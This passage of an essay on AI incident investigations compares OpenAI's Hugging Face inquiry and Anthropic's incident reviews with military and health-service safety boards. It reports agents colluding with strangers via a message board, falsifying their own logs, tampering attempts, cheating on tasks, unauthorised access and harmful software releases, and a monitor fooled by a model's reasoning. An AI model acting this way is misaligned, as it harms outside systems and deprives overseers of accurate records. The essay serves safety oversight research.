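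These limits also stopped the investigators from pursuing a promising lead. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. If so, the cause lay partly in a choice OpenAI had made months earlier, and other models with similar training could have the same weakness. Investigating this was out of scope, whereas an Air Force board that heard something similar about a pilot's training would be expected to follow it up.

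METR had said that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In a full inquiry, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, a developer would retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The August team had interviews, most of the relevant transcripts and one of the two main models.

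The question about a broader pattern was practical because in May METR had published a report on internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

### Missing and falsified records

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some gaps occurred when an agent's working environment reset, and an unknown number of transcripts ended too early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

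*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) asks why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the logs. Resets explain part of that loss, so it wasn't all carelessness. But OpenAI chose how its test environments worked and could have copied each agent's records somewhere safe as the agent produced them.

A harder problem is that agents falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries in which an agent had disguised what it did. The falsifications that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Investigators may have missed more skilful ones, so 7 per cent is a minimum. A crash can destroy an aircraft's flight recorder, but the aircraft does not falsify the data. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

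The investigators also saw attempts by agents to edit or delete messages on the message board, but none that succeeded. With an OpenAI researcher's help, they checked the 18.8 million other entries in the same storage area and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Some agents had exchanged files elsewhere, although scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small share of the total. The investigators could not rule out successful tampering with either the board or the transcripts.

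About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not rerun the task with, for example, the impossible targets removed, and count how often the model still tried to cheat. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, a later inquiry could still run that experiment.

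### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens of ordinary prose. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The three investigators had six days, so they had to delegate the reading.

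The outside investigators delegated analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind 5 per cent of the attackers. It produced well over a thousand pages. Greenblatt, quoted by Kahn, called this analysis "often missing key details, wrong, overconfidant [sic], or really hard to understand".

Wijk and colleagues also warn that Sol often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' deceptions look more innocent or their teamwork more impressive. They add that Sol might have lied, since copies of the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be unwanted. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught any.

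They reduced these risks by changing their prompts, checking passages by hand and tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The basic counts and the sequence of events are fairly reliable because they rest on records that a person can check. Claims about the agents' motives are less reliable because they depend more on which passages Sol selected.

A model from another developer could have reanalysed a sample as a check. The two models might miss some of the same problems, but the second would be less likely to excuse Sol's behaviour in the same way. OpenAI might not want a competitor to process its transcripts, though it could run a downloadable model on its own computers.

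### Comparison with a military board

| | Air Force safety board | August inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Normally the head of the command that had the accident, but the chief of safety can take over | OpenAI |
| Scope | Anything that may have contributed | Seven questions and a fixed set of dates |
| Access | Priority over the site, evidence and witnesses | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request |
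| Testimony | Can question those involved, and promise some of them confidentiality | Nine researchers, mostly about the agents and the data |
| Causes | Individuals, supervisors and the organisation | The agents' reasoning and the test they were taking |
| Publication | Analysis and recommendations stay confidential, but a legal board may report publicly | A detailed public report, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
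| Follow-up | Each recommendation has an owner and stays open until a safety official closes it | None, because OpenAI's remedies were out of scope |

The Air Force and OpenAI differ less in who convenes an investigation than in who decides what it covers. An Air Force commander also orders inquiries into accidents in the same command, but Air Force rules specify what the board should look for. OpenAI could exclude its own supervision, safeguards and training from the investigation.

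The testimony was limited for the same reason. The researchers explained how OpenAI had assembled the data and how they interpreted the agents' behaviour. The seven questions did not cover who approved the test, what monitoring they expected, or why nobody noticed the message board. Of the causal layers for AI systems, the inquiry covered the model's behaviour and some of its tools, but not the developer's decisions.

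The outsiders did better than a safety board on publication. Anyone can read their reasoning, their doubts and their estimates of the missing data.

### Was it independent?

Critics mostly object to the terms of the outside investigations rather than the work itself. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) also calls on the government to examine systemic failures.

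OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out.

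The best evidence for the critics is a footnote in the report. METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that knowing they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their claims and conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

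The investigators nevertheless consider the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while it was still working out what had happened, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and tripled their time on site after they reported gaps in the data. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they were not simply endorsing it. One of them was free to call the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

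This is a good argument for outside access, and the revised explanation of the attack shows what access can achieve. It is a much weaker defence of the investigation's scope. Another developer could now cite this precedent to exclude its training, safeguards and managers' decisions. The report is useful evidence about the agents, but it can't establish whether OpenAI ran the test responsibly.

On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise tested a safeguard that the August inquiry had to leave out, and they had more time on site than that inquiry did, but the exercise did not explain why the safeguards had failed in July.

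The incident also reached Congress, where METR's president testified on 30 September at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. A Senate committee can ask about the matters that OpenAI excluded and, unlike METR, can issue subpoenas.

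### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted questions about other developers. On 30 July Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside inquiry by METR that had not yet begun, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

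Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is reassuring about the scale of the problem, although Anthropic relied on Claude to find Claude's misconduct, much as the investigators at OpenAI relied on Sol.

In all four cases the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. On 9 September it withdrew that explanation and admitted it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, because it had relied only on their written reasoning.

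Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

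Anthropic concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and *recklessness*, pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. The experiments support this conclusion well, and OpenAI's outside investigators could not run comparable ones on the main model in their case. But Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. It suspects, with some evidence, that changes to its training have made newer models less prone to biased reasoning.

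The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, by contrast, treats the incidents as a supplier problem rather than four separate model failures, because the same outside company had built all four tests. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the models also mattered. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer ones. The same faulty test would probably have led to fewer attacks with a different model.

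Anthropic also reported that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July while testing Mythos 5. It published a report on what happened and, in October, an analysis of why. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic independently carried out its own analysis. Anthropic developed the model and AISI ran the test, so they have different reasons for embarrassment, and each can check the other's explanation.

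### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The terms of METR's inquiry into Anthropic's four incidents are much broader than those at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

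METR had listed no report on the incidents by 23 November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement. METR had already said a full inquiry could take months, so readers can infer little from the delay alone. Until the report appears, the public has only Anthropic's account of why its models behaved as they did.

The terms of METR's other work at Anthropic varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. It could still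 redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

The later terms are better for readers, who can at least tell when something important is missing. But METR negotiated them with the company it was reviewing, and a less cooperative developer could refuse them.

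## A worked example: investigating a failed AI deployment

METR could at least negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic over access, but a hospital whose AI product fails may have only its purchase contract to rely on. The following case and all its numbers are invented to show how an investigation could work in that situation.

An English hospital group uses an AI agent to decide which test results a doctor should see first. A Californian company, the developer, built the model. A British company, the deployer, configured it for hospitals and sells it to 12 groups. The agent reads each result with the patient's history and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more triggers an alert on a doctor's phone. Results with lower scores join a routine queue, which a member of staff works through.

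The group receives about 3,000 results a day, and about 59 of them need action within an hour. On 3 March the deployer's software switched to a new version of the model, and no one told the hospitals. Doctors noticed fewer pointless alerts and were pleased. On 19 March a doctor reported that a patient with a dangerously high potassium level had waited nine hours for treatment and was in intensive care.

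### From the first report to the last repair

| Date | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March, 4 pm | The group's safety director classes the event as serious | One patient in intensive care might rank only as Class C on the military's scale, but others may still be waiting |
| 19 March, 5 pm | She copies the agent's settings, tells her staff to keep all records and asks both companies to do the same | The developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, so those from before 17 February have already gone |
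| 19 March, 8 pm | The deployer restores the old version, and the agent stays in use | Switching it off would leave the wards with 3,000 unsorted results a day |
| 21 March | The deployer warns its other 11 customers | They use the same model, and a warning doesn't have to explain the cause |
| 23 March | A committee of the group's outside directors appoints a safety board | The chief executive signed the purchase contract |
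| 24 March | The group's lawyers open a separate inquiry | Patients need an explanation and may claim compensation, but staff will say more if their safety interviews stay out of it |
| 30 March to 24 April | The board interviews 26 people, starting with ward staff | Memories fade, while the settings are already safe |
| 13 April to 1 May | The board reruns both versions of the model | The developer will retire the old one on 2 May |
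| 12 June | The board publishes its findings, but no interviews | Other hospitals need the findings |
| 30 October | An outside investigator closes five of the six recommendations | Tests show that the repairs work |

The safety director's first decision departs from the military's mishap classes, which depend on the harm already done. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) uses criteria that fit this case better. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025), HSSIB considers potential as well as actual harm, how widespread a problem is, any link to health inequalities, and whether an investigation would teach anyone something new.

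The board's president is a medical director from another hospital group, which doesn't use the agent. The other members are a trained investigator, a doctor who uses the agent elsewhere, a software engineer, a specialist in blood tests, a human-factors specialist and a researcher who can run experiments on the model. Engineers from both companies advise the board.

The safety board and the lawyers share one file of scores, settings and times. Hoefer argues that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record, and here sharing the file also means the evidence for both inquiries is collected only once.

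Interviews are harder to arrange, because the group can't stop a court from demanding the notes. HSSIB could offer witnesses more protection, since Parliament has given it a "safe space" for testimony. But HSSIB opened only 16 new investigations in the year to March 2026 (HSSIB, 2026), so hospitals would have to investigate most cases like this one themselves.

The deployer's engineer agreed to an interview two weeks late, with a company lawyer in the room, and gave very short answers. The board learned more from the deployer's settings history, which showed that its software always fetched the newest version of the model. Someone had chosen that option during a trial and never changed it.

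### Counting the missed results

The board compared the 17 days before the update with the 17 days after it. Because reading all 102,000 results would have taken months, the board used the laboratory's fixed danger limits to pick out 1,200 from each period. Two doctors, who did not know the dates or the agent's scores, both judged whether each result had needed action within an hour. At three minutes per result, this took a combined 240 hours.

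| | 14 February to 2 March | 3 to 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Urgent results | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent results with no alert | 20 (2%) | 70 (7%) |
| Unnecessary alerts per day | 90 | 50 |
| Patients treated late | 2 | 9 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The increase in missed results is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate rose by five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to seven. But 70 is a minimum. The doctors also checked 600 of the March results inside the danger limits and found none urgent, but with a sample of that size, as many as 0.5% of such results could still have been urgent, or about 250 in the whole period. The hospitals had bought the agent partly to find these cases, such as a kidney reading that is normal for most people but has doubled overnight.

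The update also made the agent more accurate overall, because the unnecessary alerts it removed far outnumbered the missed results it added. In March the agent easily met the contract's requirement of 95 per cent overall accuracy, but an agent that never sent an alert would also have met it, with 98 per cent.

### What the reruns showed

The patients in March might have been harder to assess than those in February. To test this, the board gave the same March results to both versions. It ran each of the 1,000 urgent results five times and 4,000 ordinary ones once on each version, for a total of 18,000 runs.

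| Model version and alert level | Urgent results missed | Unnecessary alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, alert at 80 | 2.1% | 90 |
| New version, alert at 80 | 6.8% | 50 |
| New version, alert at 70 | 2.3% | 100 |

The first two rows closely match what happened in the hospitals, so the reruns reproduced the failure well. A change in patients did not cause the failure, since the old version did as well on the March results as it had in February. But five runs on the same result tend to come out alike, so the board learns less from 5,000 runs than it would from 5,000 different results.

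For the last row, the board applied a different alert level to the same scores, so it needed no extra runs. The row shows that the new version had usually detected the danger. In the hospitals, 47 of the 70 missed results had scored between 70 and 79, just too low for an alert. The new version gave lower scores than the old one, and nobody had adjusted the alert level.

### The narrow finding and the fuller one

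A hurried inquiry might have reported that the model missed abnormal results after an update, which delayed treatment for nine patients. The developer would have had to repair the model, but no one else would have had to change anything.

The board's fuller finding was: *The deployer installed a new version without testing it or telling its customers. The new version gave urgent results lower scores, so many fell below an alert level that the hospital group had raised. At night, one person working alone could not read the routine queue in time, and the group had already dismissed two warnings.* The table lists the five causes.

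| Cause | What the board found | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Alert setting | In November the group had the level raised from 70 to 80 to reduce alerts, and nobody planned to recheck it | At 70, the agent would have missed 23 urgent results instead of 70 |
| Staffing | In January the group cut the evening staff who read the queue from two to one | Seven of the 30 results missed at night led to late treatment, compared with two of the 40 missed by day |
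| Unannounced update | The deployer had a test of 500 urgent results but ran it only when its own code changed | The new version would have missed about 34 of them, and the old one about 10 |
| Purchase contract | It set no limit on missed urgent results and did not require notice of updates | The agent met its accuracy target throughout |
| Ignored near misses | Nurses reported missed results on 6 and 11 March, and the group closed both reports because no patient had come to harm | Five of the nine late treatments came after 11 March |

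The evidence about the alert setting and the untested update is strong, because the board could measure what would have happened otherwise. The staffing evidence is weaker, because the numbers are small and hospitals also have fewer doctors at night, so a second person reading the queue might not have prevented all seven delays. The contract helps explain why nobody was counting missed results, but it did not directly cause any result to be missed.

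### Assigning and checking the repairs

| Responsible person | Repair | How an investigator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The group's laboratory director | Send every result outside the danger limits straight to a doctor, whatever its score | Insert 160 dummy results over eight weeks, all of which must arrive |
| The deployer's technical director | Stop automatic updates, and test each new version on 2,000 urgent results first | Run a secret set of results, of which the agent may miss no more than 2% |
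| The group's operations director | Restore the second evening post | Confirm that staff read 95% of the queue within three hours, every night for three months |
| The group's head of purchasing | Limit missed urgent results in the contract, and require 30 days' notice of updates and access to records | See whether notice of the next update arrives |
| The developer's head of product | Warn deployers directly about new versions and keep the old one running for 90 days | Ask deployers whether the warning came, and run the old version on day 90 |
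| The group's safety director | Send each near-miss report about the agent to a doctor and the deployer the same day | File test reports and follow where they go |

The laboratory's repair is the most valuable, because it doesn't depend on the model or on a tired person noticing something. If all 160 dummy results arrive, the investigator can be 95% confident that the rule fails less than 2% of the time. The rule would have caught all 70 missed results, but only because the doctors had looked for missed results outside the limits. It would not catch a kidney reading that has doubled but is still in the normal range.

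Railways offer a real example of this kind of repair. Maintenance crews used to work on open lines while a lookout watched for trains. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* explains that Network Rail has moved away from relying on unassisted lookouts. More crews now work on lines closed to trains. This has made the work statistically safer, although near misses still occur.

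The developer refused to keep old versions for 90 days because of the cost, but offered to keep them for 45. The outside investigator accepted the shorter period because the deployer's tests take two weeks. The purchasing recommendation stayed open because the contract was not due for renewal until January.

Six recommendations may be too many for one incident. HSSIB made only 20 across its 16 reports in 2025/26. Its chief executive chaired a group of public bodies that found the health service was receiving more recommendations than it could absorb. HSSIB has also noted that effective investigators in other industries make a few important recommendations, which national regulators then put into practice.

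### What an investigation costs

The invented board used about 250 working days, including 30 for the two doctors who reviewed results. Based on HSSIB's real accounts, that might cost about £130,000. HSSIB spent £5.82 million in 2024/25 and had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent staff, so if each worked 220 days, it spent at least £529 per working day. The estimate excludes computing and the time of the people the board interviewed.

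Dividing HSSIB's whole budget by the 19 reports it published that year gives a higher figure of about £306,000 per report. This overstates the cost of a report, because the budget also funded training courses with more than 14,000 enrolments. But HSSIB doesn't normally need to rerun an AI model thousands of times, so a cost between the two figures seems reasonable for a case like this one.

Twelve weeks is probably optimistic. RAIB took an average of 11.7 months to publish the full investigations it completed in 2025 (RAIB, 2026). It can warn people sooner by issuing urgent safety advice and short digests. In 2025, HSSIB was also developing a faster procedure for urgent risks.

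Investigators also have to be selective. RAIB received 488 notifications in 2025, made 54 preliminary examinations and opened 16 full investigations, about one for every 30 notifications. If an investigator of AI failures received 5,000 reports a year and selected cases at the same rate, it would open about 164 investigations, roughly ten times as many as RAIB. It would need a much larger staff or a higher threshold for opening an investigation.

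England can start investigating AI failures before it has a dedicated AI body. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, announced an investigation into *ambient voice technology*, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The government plans to move HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. HSSIB would remain a separate unit, but it might then have to examine the regulator's own failures, the problem that led Congress to separate the NTSB from the US Department of Transportation.

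### What GovAI's recommendations would change

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving incident reporting in the EU and US states. It pointed out that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The table applies each recommendation to the hospital case.

| Recommendation | What it would add | What it would leave |
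|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting of near misses | Reports of any that the developer knew about | The two that the nurses reported to the hospital |
| Covering training, evaluation and internal use | Nothing, since the failure happened in hospitals | All five causes |
| Independent investigation of serious cases | An investigator whom the developer could not turn away | Access to the deployer and the hospital |
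| More reliable attribution of agents' actions | Little, since everyone knew which agent was involved | The need to record which version scored each result |
| Rules on the data developers must preserve | Older transcripts, and possibly the old version | The deployer's settings and the hospital's staff rotas |
| Safe harbours for candid early reports | Perhaps an explanation of the lower scores | The deployer's engineer, who would still want a lawyer |
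| Repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | A check on the developer's repair | The five repairs that belong to others |

Of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief, independent investigation, preserved data and follow-up would help most. They also address the worst gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry. But the brief covers developers of the most capable models, and in the hospital case only the update involved the developer. A law that followed all seven recommendations could still leave the alert setting, the night staffing, the contract and the ignored warnings to the hospital's judgement.

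*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises the focus on leading developers for a related reason. By early 2026, companies and programmers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business. Some models are also free to download and run on a personal computer. The original developer may never learn that such a model has failed, so requiring it to report failures would achieve little.

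The simplest remedy is to give deployers and large customers similar duties when a failure could seriously injure someone. A small clinic could not rerun a model 18,000 times, but it could keep a record of its settings, report near misses and let an investigator in. The law also needs to set out from the start what happens after a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists this as one of seven basic design choices.

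In Britain, medical regulation may fill some of the gap. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission on healthcare AI. Its remit included how hospitals are run as well as the products they buy, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of the 761 people and organisations that answered its call for evidence thought the current rules were insufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

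The Royal College of Radiologists says the commission recommended continuous monitoring in real use, public safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Continuous monitoring would probably have caught the March failure sooner if it had tracked missed urgent results as well as overall accuracy.

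### Where the military model runs out

The hospital board needed three organisations in two countries to agree before it could restore the evening post, lower the alert level and stop the update. An air force commander could have ordered all three changes. As Benneyworth rightly says, no single organisation can manage the safety of healthcare AI, but when organisations share responsibility, each can wait for the others to act.

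**Trade secrets.** The developer would not tell the board what it had changed in training, so nobody outside the company knows why the new version gave lower scores. The hospitals could still repair their system, but other products may also rely on the model's scores, for example to rank insurance claims, and their owners don't know whether the change affects them. Military boards examine secret equipment too, but their members hold clearances and work for the same government that owns it. In an AI investigation, one board member could inspect the training records at the developer's offices and report only whether the change could affect other customers.

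Copies of the same model can fail in thousands of places on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, so one defect can affect many of them. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such failures as an open problem. The March update could count as one incident, nine late treatments or 70 missed results. The board conducted a single investigation but recorded every patient separately.

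Having many copies also gives investigators better evidence. Of the deployer's other 11 customers, four also sent alerts at 80, and all four found more missed results after the update. The seven that sent alerts at 70 found no clear increase. This difference supports the board's finding about the alert level without further experiments.

Combining the groups' data could have exposed the failure much sooner, but no one had the job of doing so. If the five groups that used a level of 80 are the same size, together they handle about 295 urgent results a day. Their combined missed results would have risen from about six a day to 21, and somebody could have noticed that increase within a day or two.

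Hardly anyone has investigated both a hospital accident and an AI model. HSSIB's team includes people from aviation, rail and defence, which suggests that experienced investigators can move between industries if specialists support them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers approve panels of technical experts before anything goes wrong, and consider requiring a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would pay for more investigations, but an insurer has a stake in what the report concludes, so it should not choose the experts for a particular case.

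By the time the board published its report on 12 June, the developer had released two newer versions, so the measured error rates were for models the hospitals no longer used. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the healthcare AI commission's view that AI products "may iterate rapidly" and perform differently in different settings, whereas existing rules mostly suit products that stay the same.

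*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow more than sevenfold during an average RAIB investigation. Findings about a particular model will therefore go out of date quickly, but those about untested updates, contracts and night staffing should last longer.

A hospital could also refuse updates until an investigation ends. That would give the board a stable system to study, but patients would miss any improvements. In this case the new version, with its alert level set correctly, was about as safe as the old one. A few days of testing would have shown that before 3 March.
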